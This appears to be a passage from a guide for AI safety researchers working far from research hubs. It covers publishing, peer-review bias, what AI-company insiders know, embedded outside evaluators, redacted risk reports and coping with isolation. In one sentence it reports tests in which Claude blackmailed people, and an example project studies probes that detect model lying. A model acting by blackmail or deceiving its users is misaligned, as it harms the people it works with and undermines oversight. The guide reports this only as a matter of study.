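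Computer scientists show a similar bias. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, studied a data-mining conference where two reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names and two could not. Seeing them raised the odds of a favourable recommendation by a factor of 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for authors at top universities and 2.10 for those at top companies.

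Early votes matter as well. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one upvote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote them, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. On a forum with weighted votes, a few friends whose votes count for more could presumably have a larger effect.

None of these experiments involved AI safety or measured the effect of where authors live. The reviewers had agreed to read the paper, whereas forum readers can ignore a post, so names may matter more on a forum. LessWrong could test this by hiding authors' names from a random half of readers for a month.

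### From a forum post to a cited method

In August 2020 someone using the name nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT: the logit lens* on LessWrong, with no institution attached. GPT-2, the language model it examined, processes text in a series of layers and converts the last layer's output into a prediction of the next word. Nostalgebraist applied the same conversion to the earlier layers, which shows what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. The early predictions were often poor and moved towards the final prediction layer by layer.

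In March 2023, about two and a half years after the logit lens post, Belrose, Furman and colleagues, several of whom worked with EleutherAI, cited it in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They had found the original method unreliable on some models, so they trained a small correction for each layer. By then "logit lens" was a standard term in interpretability.

Nostalgebraist's post made one observation, showed it clearly in pictures, and let anyone test it, because GPT-2 was free to download. Other authors can copy these advantages, but nostalgebraist also had a blog with existing readers, which is harder to copy. Most posts by unaffiliated authors never become standard methods, so this case shows only that a researcher can succeed without an institution's name. It is weak evidence about the effect of distance, because the pseudonym also hid the author's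 location.

### Choosing a form of publication

The times below begin when the write-up is finished, and they are typical rather than guaranteed.

| Form | Time to publish | Main readers | Feedback | What it shows an employer or funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Same day, or after review for a first post | People already in AI safety | Comments within days, or none | Clear thinking and choice of question |
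| arXiv preprint | A few days | Machine-learning researchers | Little, unless the author asks for it | Ability to complete and write up a study |
| Workshop paper | Two to four months | Reviewers and people at the workshop | Two or three short reviews, and questions at the poster | That outside reviewers found it worth presenting |
| Replication with public code | Same day | People who use the original method | Bug reports and perhaps a reply from the original authors | Technical skill and care |

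arXiv, the site where most machine-learning researchers post papers before peer review, may ask a first-time author to find an endorser who has already published there. A mentor from a remote programme can often do this. In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section also stopped accepting surveys and position papers that had not passed peer review, so someone writing about AI policy may have to start with a forum or a journal.

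Workshops are small meetings attached to the big conferences, with lower standards and shorter papers. Most hide authors' names from reviewers, which helps an unknown author. Many expect someone to present the work in person, so authors who can't travel should ask about remote presentation before they submit.

A replication is often the best first publication for someone with technical skills and no reputation. The original researchers have already explained why the question matters, and an employer can run the code instead of trusting the author. The author also has a good reason to write to the original researchers, who will want to know whether their result holds. A replication shows less about the author's ability to find a good question than original research does, so the next project should be original.

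A team can put the paper on arXiv, publish the code and write a 600-word forum post on the main result in the same week. The post takes about a day to write and reaches people who might not otherwise find the paper.

### The dispute over forums and academic publishing

People who prefer forums mostly cite speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference begins. Peer review is also unreliable in machine learning, where some overworked reviewers have used ChatGPT to do their reviews.

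Writing a conference paper also takes time away from research. One alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience expected that submitting to conferences would halve the output of some projects, and that the loss would be greater if it influenced which questions people chose. He reaches neuroscientists by writing posts for them and emailing them to ask for comments. Some have told him he may be the first person outside their close circle to read their paper in detail.

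Defenders of academic publishing replied that he was unusually proactive and already had a PhD. A junior researcher without one needs a record that strangers can check. They also argued that researchers underrate publication because most of the benefit goes to other people, who can build on the work. Forum authors can easily believe they are making progress when a specialist reviewer would tell them that someone had already done the same work. Academics in language processing have similarly complained that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods.

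Forum moderators can also miss serious errors in the posts they select. LessWrong's moderators specially promoted a post about solar storms, and readers later questioned its accuracy. One reader showed it to an expert, who judged that most of the plasma physics was wrong. A moderator then conceded that the post probably contained more errors than he would have wanted, though he still thought its main point held. Reviewers who knew the subject might have caught the mistakes before publication. But the correction appeared under the post, where later readers could find it, and journals are often slow to do the same.

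David Krueger, the Montreal professor mentioned earlier, asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in academic venues. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. The first reason makes sense for someone in a Berkeley office, but a researcher working alone in Nairobi has the most to gain from being read by strangers. Peer review that hides names also removes some of the advantage of being well known. Most of the conference papers counted earlier had no traceable link to a known safety organisation, so outsiders do get published.

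Researchers far from a hub therefore have more reason to publish academically than well-connected researchers, at least for experimental work. Work on theory and strategy fits less easily into machine-learning conferences, and a forum may be the only place where anyone will discuss it. *An Alignment Journal* describes plans for a peer-reviewed alignment journal, which could give such work expert review.

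### Common reasons why posts fail

Many writers never say what question their post answers. LessWrong's moderators reject submissions whose opening doesn't explain the goal, and ask authors to make the main point obvious in the first couple of paragraphs. Three sentences are usually enough to do both, and busy readers who stop there will still have learned something. An invented example for the earlier project on probes might read: "We tested whether a probe trained to detect lying in one model still works after the model is updated. It missed 40% of the lies it had caught before. Developers who rely on such probes should retrain them after every update."

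Other posts repeat existing work or argue against a position without naming anyone who holds it. Authors can find most duplication by searching the forums and Google Scholar for an afternoon, and LessWrong's monthly open threads are a good place to ask whether they missed anything. Authors who find that someone has already done the work can often turn theirs into a replication. They should link to the earlier work near the top, which also shows moderators that they know the subject.

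Length is the easiest problem to fix. LessWrong advises newcomers to start with something short, so that they don't write thousands of words before learning of a serious flaw. The EA Forum recommends putting a summary at the top, especially on longer posts. A researcher with a 10,000-word draft could first publish the strongest result in under 1,000 words and see which questions people ask.

Friends outside the field can test a draft by reading only the first paragraph and saying what the author found. Both forums have also offered free help from a professional editor, but Justis wrote in *PSA* that the EA Forum limited it to users with at least 200 karma. Newcomers, who need this help most, will have to earn that karma first. Useful comments on other people's posts are a good way to do so, and they also make the author's name familiar before the first post appears.

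## Keeping up with what insiders know

The information gap is the difference between what people in hubs or AI companies know and what a remote researcher can find out at the same time. Searching the forums and Google Scholar turns up only published work, so a remote researcher can spend three months on an idea that people in Berkeley gave up on last year without writing down why it failed.

### Four kinds of information

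Moving to a hub closes some parts of the gap and leaves others almost as wide as before.

| Information | Would a move to a hub give it? | How to get it from a distance |
|---|---|---|
| Views and arguments nobody has written down | Mostly, through everyday conversation | Calls, live discussions and interviews |
| Drafts and private documents | Partly, because authors share them with people they know | Asking the author |
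| News of jobs, grants and reputations | Partly; most openings become public, but reputations rarely do | Newsletters, and mentors who know the people involved |
| Secrets of AI companies | No, apart from rumours | Only a job at the company or a contract to evaluate it |

Drafts matter most in strategy and governance, where people often discuss an idea in shared documents for months before it becomes a paper. They never release some of these documents because they fear the ideas could help someone do harm. Even readers with access may not get the full picture. Some years ago, an outsider read a small sample of private governance documents and noticed that they all assumed developers could make AI safe at a reasonable cost, which many technical researchers openly doubted at the time.

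Reputations are harder to learn about than jobs and grants. A remote researcher can read that a fellowship is open, but not that one of its mentors cancels half of his meetings. People say such things in private and seldom put them in writing.

### Views that exist only in conversation

*Big Picture AI Safety*, an interview study that FAR.AI published in 2024, is the best evidence on unwritten views. Many of the field's opinions existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices, so the interviewer spoke to 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The questions covered what the first human-level AI would look like, how it could cause a catastrophe, what might prevent one and what mistakes the field had made.

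The experts disagreed more than the interviewer had expected. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be much like today's language models, while four expected something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Four thought it likely that progress would become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought it unlikely. The interviewer concluded that the field was more divided on important questions than an outsider might think.

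These numbers are small, and they don't add up to 17 because not everyone discussed every topic. The interviewer chose people partly to get a variety of opinions, which would tend to produce disagreement. But nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, and including its staff would probably have widened the split.

The study also didn't ask outsiders what they thought the experts believed, so the claim about outsiders is only the interviewer's impression. Someone could test it by asking both remote researchers and people in hubs to predict the experts' answers before seeing them. If both groups guessed equally badly, living in a hub would be less informative than it seems.

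Writing views down takes time as well. Most of the interviews were one to four months old when the interviewer wrote them up, and one was a year old.

### What a company employee knows

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, the Berkeley nonprofit, has tried to put a number on the value of company secrets. In Buck and Anders's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), he imagines two ways of learning more:

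- a crystal ball that tells him everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now
- a job at a leading AI company, with the private information that employees normally get

He then estimates that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if *n* were about 2.5 months. The employees he asked gave a similar answer on average, though he would like someone to do a proper survey.

The number measures how useful the information is, so it can't be read as a typical delay. Some of what employees know becomes public within weeks, and some never does. The number also leaves out other advantages of the job, such as using new models early. Employees can run their own experiments on those models and learn things they couldn't learn by reading a colleague's results.

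Shlegeris considers three areas:

- **Safety work.** He thinks this is where employees' knowledge matters most. They know how their company trains a model's character, what goes wrong during training and how colleagues react to signs of trouble. Some have moderately changed their views on the risks because of it, while others say it made little difference to them.
- **What new models can do.** OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, secret for about ten months. Companies now release models sooner because of competition. Anthropic held back its model Mythos, but published test results a month after staff began using it.
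- **Technical methods.** Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to balance a model's size against its training data before Google DeepMind published the rule. Shlegeris thinks that few such secrets matter for safety, and that models anyone can download reveal much of what researchers need to know.

The long delays for GPT-4 and o1 are therefore extreme cases, and he doesn't expect employees to have such a lead today. Employees also know little about rival companies, and their own employer keeps some information from them. He guesses that a technical employee learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and an outsider like him doesn't.

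The estimate is one person's judgement, checked against the opinions of people he knows. He could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since outsiders can't tell how much they haven't heard. But his examples make a much larger figure, such as two years, hard to believe.

Shlegeris expects the gap to shrink for now and perhaps grow later. If one company pulled far ahead, it would be under less pressure to release its best models and could keep them for its own research. Faster progress would also make any delay matter more. If the field began to move twice as fast, outsiders would miss as much in 2.5 months as they previously missed in five. Some laws could help narrow the gap. California's SB 53 requires companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally, although outsiders may learn little from those reports.

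### The second gap

Shlegeris compares an employee with himself, but he is far better informed than most outsiders. He talks to company researchers all the time and hears the rumours. His contacts tell him things that are not widely known but that their employers wouldn't mind him knowing. Occasionally someone tells him what sounds like an important commercial secret.

A remote researcher in Nairobi or Kagoshima also has to close the gap between what they know and what Shlegeris knows. He doesn't estimate that gap, and nobody else seems to have done so. The remote researcher would be roughly 3.5 months behind an employee if it is one month, and about 8.5 months behind if it is six.

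People deciding whether to move need to know the size of this second gap. Moving to Berkeley would not give a researcher the 2.5 months that come with a company job, but it might give them much of what Shlegeris hears over lunch. They wouldn't get it at once, because Shlegeris has spent years earning people's trust.

An inexpensive survey could measure the second gap by listing 20 findings from the past year and asking 30 researchers in hubs and 30 elsewhere when they first heard of each. People would misremember some dates, but they could check many of them against emails and chat logs. The survey should report results by subject, because the gap probably varies a great deal. Someone who studies downloadable models can see nearly everything that matters to the work, while someone outside a company who designs safeguards for its internal systems has to guess how those systems work.

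### Safety research that companies don't publish

*On closed-door AI safety research*, written by a MATS fellow in 2025, presents evidence that companies keep some safety research secret, though outsiders might expect them to withhold only their commercial methods. The fellow searched for the publication policies of three companies and questioned current and former staff.

People who have worked at OpenAI give different accounts of how much of its safety work it publishes. Calvin French-Owen wrote after leaving that most of it goes unpublished. Leo Gao, who works there, said the company publishes most of its research on risks to human survival. Both could be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing work on everyday risks such as hate speech and self-harm. Steven Adler, another former employee, said colleagues had resisted some of his attempts to publish research that drew attention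 to the largest risks. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish research that described a problem without offering a solution.

Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to a *Financial Times* article that the fellow cites. Two Anthropic researchers described a freer system, in which teams weigh the value of publishing against the effort it takes.

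Companies have several possible motives for withholding safety research. A method that makes models more reliable also attracts customers, so sharing it helps competitors. A company may not want to reveal a safeguard it considers too expensive to use. Publishing a problem can bring bad press, and a reader of the post recalled newspapers attacking Anthropic after it reported that Claude had blackmailed people in tests. The fellow found a parallel in interviews with people who work on self-driving cars, some of whom regarded safety data as a competitive advantage.

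The less suspicious explanations probably account for more of the unpublished work. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and small engineering improvements may not seem worth the effort. Publishing some findings would help people bypass a model's safeguards. The MATS fellow was confident that companies withhold some safety research, but much less sure why. The evidence comes from a handful of people, most of them connected to OpenAI, and nobody has counted the unpublished studies.

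Withheld research makes it harder for outsiders to choose a project. They may repeat work a company finished months ago, or avoid an obvious question because they wrongly assume a company is working on it. An outsider could complete two consecutive three-month projects during a six-month embargo.

Repeating a company's unpublished work can still be useful, because other people can check and use only the public version. Remote researchers who worry about duplication can also study questions that companies have little reason to pursue, such as weaknesses shared by several companies' models.

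Living in a hub like San Francisco may help a little. A former OpenAI employee told the fellow that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, which the fellow thought might help companies located near each other. But one remark isn't enough to tell how much unaffiliated researchers in the city hear.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, a few outsiders have been able to see company secrets without becoming employees. Before then, outside evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before its release, although OpenAI had given some of them early versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need more access than this. A model can do damage inside a company long before its release, and the danger also depends on how well the company monitors it. Evaluators who see only the finished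 model can't check for earlier damage or assess the company's monitoring.

In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, the model-testing nonprofit, access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help people do harm. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

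EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Apollo Research wrote in September that it had taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, which works inside a company with the same access as employees.

METR had worked with much less access before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

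These arrangements narrow the gap between what companies and evaluators know, but remote researchers benefit only from what the evaluators publish. Researchers in the same building as METR may not learn much more. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the staff directly involved are allowed to know about an unreleased model. They refer to it by a codename, even among colleagues.

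### One finding and three readers

A dispute about the speed of Anthropic's research shows when different people could learn the same thing. In August 2026 Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate there was a factor of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

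METR read the private version and published its opinion on 5 November in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. It also thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The same day, METR published a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing in October.

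| Reader | Learns that the threshold might already have been crossed | Sees the supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employee with access to the private report | August | August or earlier, depending on their team |
| Berkeley researcher outside METR | 5 November, unless someone talks | Only what METR could publish |
| Remote researcher who follows METR | 5 November | Only what METR could publish |

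An employee who read the private report in August was 66 to 96 days ahead of the public. That is close to Shlegeris's estimate, but a single case can't confirm it. The Berkeley researcher may have heard a rumour before the public release, but if METR's staff followed their own rules, sharing an office with them gave no head start.

A remote researcher who relied on a weekly newsletter would have waited up to seven more days. Subscribing to METR's own updates would have avoided that delay.

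The employee's lead probably mattered less than its length suggests. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, so readers of the public report were about right about the size of the speed-up but wrong about how sure Anthropic was. That mistake would have mattered to someone writing about whether companies respect their own warning thresholds, but hardly at all to someone studying how a small model does arithmetic.

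Missing evidence is a bigger problem than the delay. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the redacted material in general terms. But it added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

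A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Moving to Berkeley won't help a researcher who wants the same evidence.

### Ways to narrow the gap

Shlegeris had earlier proposed spreading unwritten arguments by sending the people who know them to other cities. He and several others had travelled from the San Francisco Bay Area to the American East Coast to attend meetups for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. In *EA residencies as an outreach activity*, he suggested that a longer stay in one place might achieve more.

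He reasoned that many arguments in effective altruism, including those about AI risk, were hard to find online or had never been written up clearly. Those in print were often sketches that could interest people but had many gaps. Readers who remained sceptical usually had a specific objection that the writer hadn't addressed. A visitor could answer that objection in a few minutes, but an article that covered every objection would be far too long.

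Shlegeris reported that the trip had gone mostly as he predicted, but that was his own impression. He was also trying to recruit people, so new members would have counted as a success even if nobody understood the arguments better. To try this, a local group could invite one researcher for a week, write down its members' questions beforehand, and check a month later which ones the visit answered.

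BlueDot instead brought people to the hub. Its *Context Week* describes a four-day residential programme in Berkeley for 24 people, some already working in the field, from 31 August to 3 September 2026. Participants read primary sources about AI's abilities and risks and debated positions assigned by the organisers. They also compared strategies for dealing with advanced AI, talked one-to-one with practitioners and wrote memos about their career options.

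Assigned positions suit this purpose well, because people have to learn the best arguments for views they don't hold. But BlueDot Impact has reported no outcomes. It published its write-up on 10 September, a week after the programme ended, which was too soon to tell whether anyone had made better decisions. The experiment is over, and people who fill in the form now may not get a reply.

Online discussions cost much less. In April 2026, the reading groups BlueDot funds on model evaluations, governance and cybersecurity drew a total of about 120 people a week. Members who attend live can ask an author what went wrong during the research, which papers tend to leave out. Speakers are usually more guarded in recorded sessions because they know strangers will watch. Nobody has tested whether people who attend or watch end up better informed than people who only read the papers.

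Newsletters work best for news of jobs, grants and courses, because the people offering them want to publicize them. The AISafety.com newsletter and one or two more for jobs and funding are probably enough. Nobody will write about a supervisor's bad reputation in a newsletter, so applicants should ask two former members of the team about the supervisor before accepting a place.

Asking authors for drafts takes little effort, although there are no figures on how often they agree. They are more likely to agree if the request mentions a specific result, describes the sender's current work in two sentences and offers comments by a set date. Authors usually have too few careful readers, so a page of good comments is a fair exchange for a draft. The sender should also ask who else may see it, because an author would probably stop sharing drafts if one were passed on without permission.

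A half-hour call can reveal what even a draft leaves out. Useful questions include:

- What have you tried in the past year that didn't work?
- Which common view in your area do you think is wrong?
- What would you work on if you had another six months?
- Is anyone already doing the project I have in mind?

Two such calls a month take about three hours, including preparation. They add up to 24 conversations a year, more than the FAR.AI interviewer held. A researcher who asks everyone the same questions could publish the answers with permission. That would help other people far from a hub and give busy researchers a better reason to accept a call.

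### Distance and independent judgement

Some people think remote researchers are better off hearing less from insiders. Several of FAR.AI's interviewees named insularity and a lack of independent thought among the field's mistakes. Newcomers who rely on people in a hub for help finding a job have good reason to agree with those people.

Insiders are sometimes wrong about their own subject, too. Shlegeris recalls that ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it, and that a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised employees of American companies. People who believe their employer has the best method may also pay less attention to outside research.

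The friendships that bring a researcher news can also make it awkward to publish a harsh conclusion. SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not act as a real check on Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked from Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the details of METR's access, but the objection still applies.

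Working remotely doesn't guarantee independent thinking, however. Remote researchers mostly read the same forums as everyone else, where established users' votes count for more. They may therefore absorb the popular views of the hubs without hearing the doubts people there express in private. If the FAR.AI interviewer is right that outsiders underestimate how divided the field is, some remote researchers will defer to a consensus that doesn't exist.

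Remote researchers can protect their judgement by writing a page before a call or visit on what they think and how confident they are, then noting afterwards what changed and why. If an argument changed their mind, they should be able to write it down for someone who wasn't there. If they can't, they may have been swayed more by the people they were talking to than by the argument.

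## Coping with isolation and lack of feedback

A couple of calls a month can keep a researcher informed, but they don't replace colleagues. People who work alone often say they feel isolated, which can mean at least four things: they are lonely, they have nobody to catch their mistakes early, they have nobody to set and check their goals, or they doubt that their work matters. It helps to know which, because sharing an office with web designers may relieve a researcher's loneliness but won't help them find the flaw in an experiment.

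### Four troubles that people call isolation

One researcher tried independent alignment work for two months, spending the first at home and the second at a desk in a local effective altruism office. Working in the office helped a lot, because people there insisted on breaks and were around to hear about a bad week or celebrate a good one. At home, such conversations happen only if someone arranges them. Friends outside the field can't always offer the same support. One newcomer to AI safety saw friends' interest turn to worry and began to change the subject. An early sign of loneliness is going several days without talking to anyone about the work.

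A second independent researcher struggled to improve without feedback from more experienced people, and found it hard to tell whether to drop an idea. Someone working alone can build for months on a wrong assumption that colleagues would often have caught at the next team meeting. The mistake may also be strategic. The researcher in Kagoshima who gave up after four years, rmoehn, later thought that a mentor should have steered him towards studying first. It is a warning sign if nobody else has seen the plan, the code or the results for a month.

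Goals can slip when nobody else is following the work. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, rmoehn recalls that he didn't notice he was dawdling until the end of 2019 and got it under control early the next year, when his funding was already ending. He wished he had started with a patient mentor who had time for a weekly video call and would decide how to run it, since he wouldn't have known how. A deadline that has slipped twice without anyone else knowing is a good reason to find someone to report to. People can also be too hard on themselves when nobody tells them they have done enough. A software engineer on a study grant planned 25 hours of concentrated work a week, managed about 20, and felt guilty despite being pleased with the results.

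Doubt was the hardest thing for rmoehn to overcome. He could see whether software worked, but when he did research he was always unsure whether he was doing anything useful. Much alignment research is meant to prevent disasters that haven't happened, so researchers can't easily check its value and depend on other people's reactions. Researchers who get no reactions can mistake the silence for negative feedback. An early sign of this is wanting to switch to a new area before anyone has criticised their work in the old one.

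### Lonely in a hub, in good company at home

The second of those researchers lived in London and had come close to getting jobs there, but still had to chase every bit of feedback. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes similar problems at a summer residency at Constellation in Berkeley, where some residents felt isolated and others burned out. One resident arrived with plenty of contacts but burned out quickly and moved back towards a conventional career. That person already found it hard to separate work from private life, and people in Berkeley talked about AI at lunch, at home and at parties.

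Many people who work from home, on the other hand, are not isolated. Efimov, Krick and colleagues (2025), in *When do employees feel isolated when working from home?*, surveyed 512 German employees five times between April 2021 and October 2022. They sorted them into three groups:

- 27% worked mostly from home and felt little isolation
- 36% worked mostly from home and felt isolated
- 37% worked from home only about two days a week and felt isolated

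Poor communication was one of the clearest differences between the two groups who worked mostly from home. Each extra point on a five-point scale of misunderstandings and awkward communication was associated with 2.4 times the odds of being in the isolated group. The employees who felt little isolation also rated their own performance highest. The survey can't show whether the isolation came first, and it took place during a pandemic, when people had other reasons to miss their colleagues.

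### How much lonelier remote work makes people

The average effect of remote work on loneliness seems to be small. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Remote work frequency and loneliness among United Kingdom employees*, followed 7,601 people across two surveys between 2021 and 2024. They compared each person's answers over time, so lasting differences such as shyness can't explain the result. On a scale from 3 to 9, loneliness rose by 0.059 points with each step up in how often people worked at home, from "never" to "sometimes", "often" and "always".

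Going from "never" to "always" therefore adds about 0.18 points (3 × 0.059), roughly a ninth of a standard deviation. For comparison, marrying was associated with a fall of 0.23 points. Remote work may not account for all of this small increase, since people who become lonelier for other reasons might also start working at home more.

Chen and colleagues suggest that remote workers should post more on social media, because loneliness rose less steeply with remote work among people who posted often. Their figures give little support for this advice, since posting every day instead of never lowers predicted loneliness by only about 0.05 points for someone who always works at home.

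Doctoral students are a closer match for independent researchers, because they spend years on a question that may lead nowhere. *The impact of PhD studies on mental health* (Bergvall, Fernström et al., 2025) examined prescription records for every PhD student in Sweden. Before starting, future students used psychiatric medication about as often as comparable people with a master's degree. An earlier version of the study estimated that use was 40% higher by the fifth year than before the PhD. Use then fell around the time a typical student finishes, which suggests that the PhD itself causes some of the harm.

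Despite the 40% rise, most students never need treatment. In *PhD Studies Hurt Mental Health, But Less than Previously Feared*, Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues found that about 7% of Swedish PhD students receive medication or a diagnosis for depression in a given year, and about 5% for anxiety. Questionnaires give much higher figures. In *Mental Health Among Spanish Doctoral Students*, 46.5% of 1,265 students in Barcelona scored above the cut-off for depression. Questionnaires include people who never see a doctor, but they also tend to overstate illness.

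Neither Swedish study shows how much of the harm comes from isolation. *The supervisory relationship as a predictor of mental health outcomes* (Mavrogalou-Foti, Kambouri and Çili, 2024) provides some evidence about supervision, from a survey of 141 doctoral students in Britain. Those who described their supervisors as indecisive and ambiguous reported more depression, anxiety and stress. The survey took place only once, so unhappy students may have judged their supervisors more harshly.

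All this applies only partly to self-directed researchers. The British study excluded self-employed people. Unlike employees and PhD students, independent researchers have no institution that expects something from them, so the effect on them could be larger. But they also control their own time, and *All the Lonely People*, a review of research on work and loneliness, links greater autonomy to less loneliness.

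### Surveys of people in AI safety

The most relevant survey covered 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, including 17 who worked in AI safety and 20 who hoped to. Of the 36 who answered a question about feeling lonely or disconnected while pursuing such a career, 14 (39%) said "often" or "always" and another 12 said "sometimes". The organiser also interviewed 35 people and noticed some sadness in many of the conversations.

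These figures may not be unusual. In *Workplace and non-workplace loneliness*, a survey of 5,400 employees in Spain, 40.7% of those actively working reported loneliness at work. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that people in AI safety are lonelier than other workers.

A larger survey covered people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. Spencer Greenberg, a psychology writer whose team ran the survey, presented the results in 2026 on a podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Loneliness or isolation affected 32%, while 68% had trouble switching off from work and 60% had imposter syndrome, the fear of not being good enough for one's job. About 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

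The respondents chose to take part, and the headline figures combine people in hubs with people elsewhere, so the survey can't show whether distance makes these problems worse. Readers disagreed about the causes. One pointed out that early-career academics report similar problems, and blamed short contracts and competition for jobs. Another thought that working on possible catastrophes adds to the burden. If the first reader is right, ordinary measures such as better supervision and longer contracts should help a good deal.

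### Remedies and what they cost

The costs and hours below are rough estimates. No one seems to have run trials of these remedies among AI safety researchers, so the evidence is mostly personal accounts.

| Remedy | Cost a month | Hours a month | Helps most with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly call with a peer | Free | 4–6 | Goals |
| Paid adviser | $200–$400 | 3–5 | Mistakes, doubt |
| Online co-working | Free | Almost none extra | Goals, loneliness |
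| Desk in a shared office | $100–$300 | Travel time | Loneliness |
| Local group | Free, apart from travel | 2–8 | Loneliness, doubt |
| Residence | Varies | Full-time | Loneliness, goals |

A weekly call works best with a fixed order. Each person says what they promised last week, what they did and what they will do next, and the group spends the remaining time on one problem from each person. Someone who had spent about three years in places with little or no effective altruism community found regular video chats with the same few people more helpful than forums or Slack, though much worse than meeting in person. But peers at the same stage can't always provide expert judgement. For example, rmoehn organised a remote writing group for alignment researchers from October 2019 and still wanted a mentor when he left the field the following March.

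**A paid adviser** can provide that judgement. In the Australian and New Zealand survey, people in technical work rated lack of mentorship as a bigger obstacle (3.3 out of 5) than lack of local contacts (2.15), so they might benefit more from spending $200 on two hours of advice than on a desk. The software engineer on the study grant spent some of the money on tutors and learned noticeably faster. A former project lead from SPAR or AI Safety Camp would be a good choice. The British findings on supervision suggest choosing someone who gives clear answers, even if a better-known researcher is available.

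Strangers online will sometimes criticise work for free. *Research without permission* describes how its author posted her ideas on LessWrong and in chat groups. She valued the replies because the people there, unlike her friends, had no reason to protect her. But nobody there has to reply, so a researcher with a deadline needs at least one reader who has promised to give feedback.

In online co-working, people join a video call, say what they plan to do, work with their microphones off and report back at the end. It is free to try for a fortnight. A desk in a shared office gives people company even if nobody else there works on AI.

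Local groups are easy to miss. A London researcher asked online for other independent researchers to work alongside, and learned from a reply that there was a directory of AI safety communities. Where there is no AI safety group, a programmers' meetup or university seminar can provide company and some technical criticism.

A residence can give researchers both housing and company. CEEALAR, in Blackpool, England, aims to support people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks but lack financial security, connections or a track record, as many researchers far from a hub do. It has set out how it expects to help and how it would measure success, but these plans don't show whether it works. Applicants should ask about the price and length of stay, how many current residents work on AI safety, and what the last ten residents to leave did next.

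Some people need help with their mental health rather than their research. Rethink Wellbeing runs free group programmes based on cognitive behavioural therapy. It says earlier programmes may have added four to eight productive hours a week, though the provider's own estimate may be too high. Many people don't look for help. One coach in the effective altruism community received only about a dozen enquiries outside conferences in nearly five years. Podcast host Rodriguez (2026) reports that some survey respondents felt less anxious once they began concrete work, so a small project with a clear end may also help.

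### A month with three rounds of feedback

Suppose a full-time researcher wants to know whether a probe that detects lying still works after a developer updates the model. The researcher has four weeks, an adviser who charges $100 an hour, and a weekly call with a peer.

| When | What to send | To whom | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday of week 1 | One-page plan | Adviser | What could make the result meaningless? |
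| Monday of week 3 | Main graph and half a page of text | Adviser and peer | What else could explain this? |
| Monday of week 4 | Full draft | Adviser and one outside specialist | Which claim would you not defend? |

In the first round, the adviser might point out that the updated model may lie less often, leaving too few lies to test the probe on. Adding more test questions takes a day in week 1, but discovering the problem in week 4 could mean repeating the whole experiment. In the second round, the peer might ask how often the probe flags honest answers as lies. In the third, the specialist might object that the draft generalizes about updates after testing only one.

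The researcher should contact the specialist in week 1 with the date and length of the draft, so that a specialist who is too busy can decline while there is still time to ask someone else. If the specialist agrees but hasn't sent comments by the Thursday of week 4, the researcher can finish the draft using only the adviser's comments.

| Task | Researcher's hours |
|---|---|
| Preparing the plan and discussing it | 3 |
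| Preparing the graph and discussing it | 3 |
| Going through comments on the draft and revising it | 6 |
| Four calls with the peer | 4 |
| Reading the peer's work in return | 3 |
| Total | 19 |

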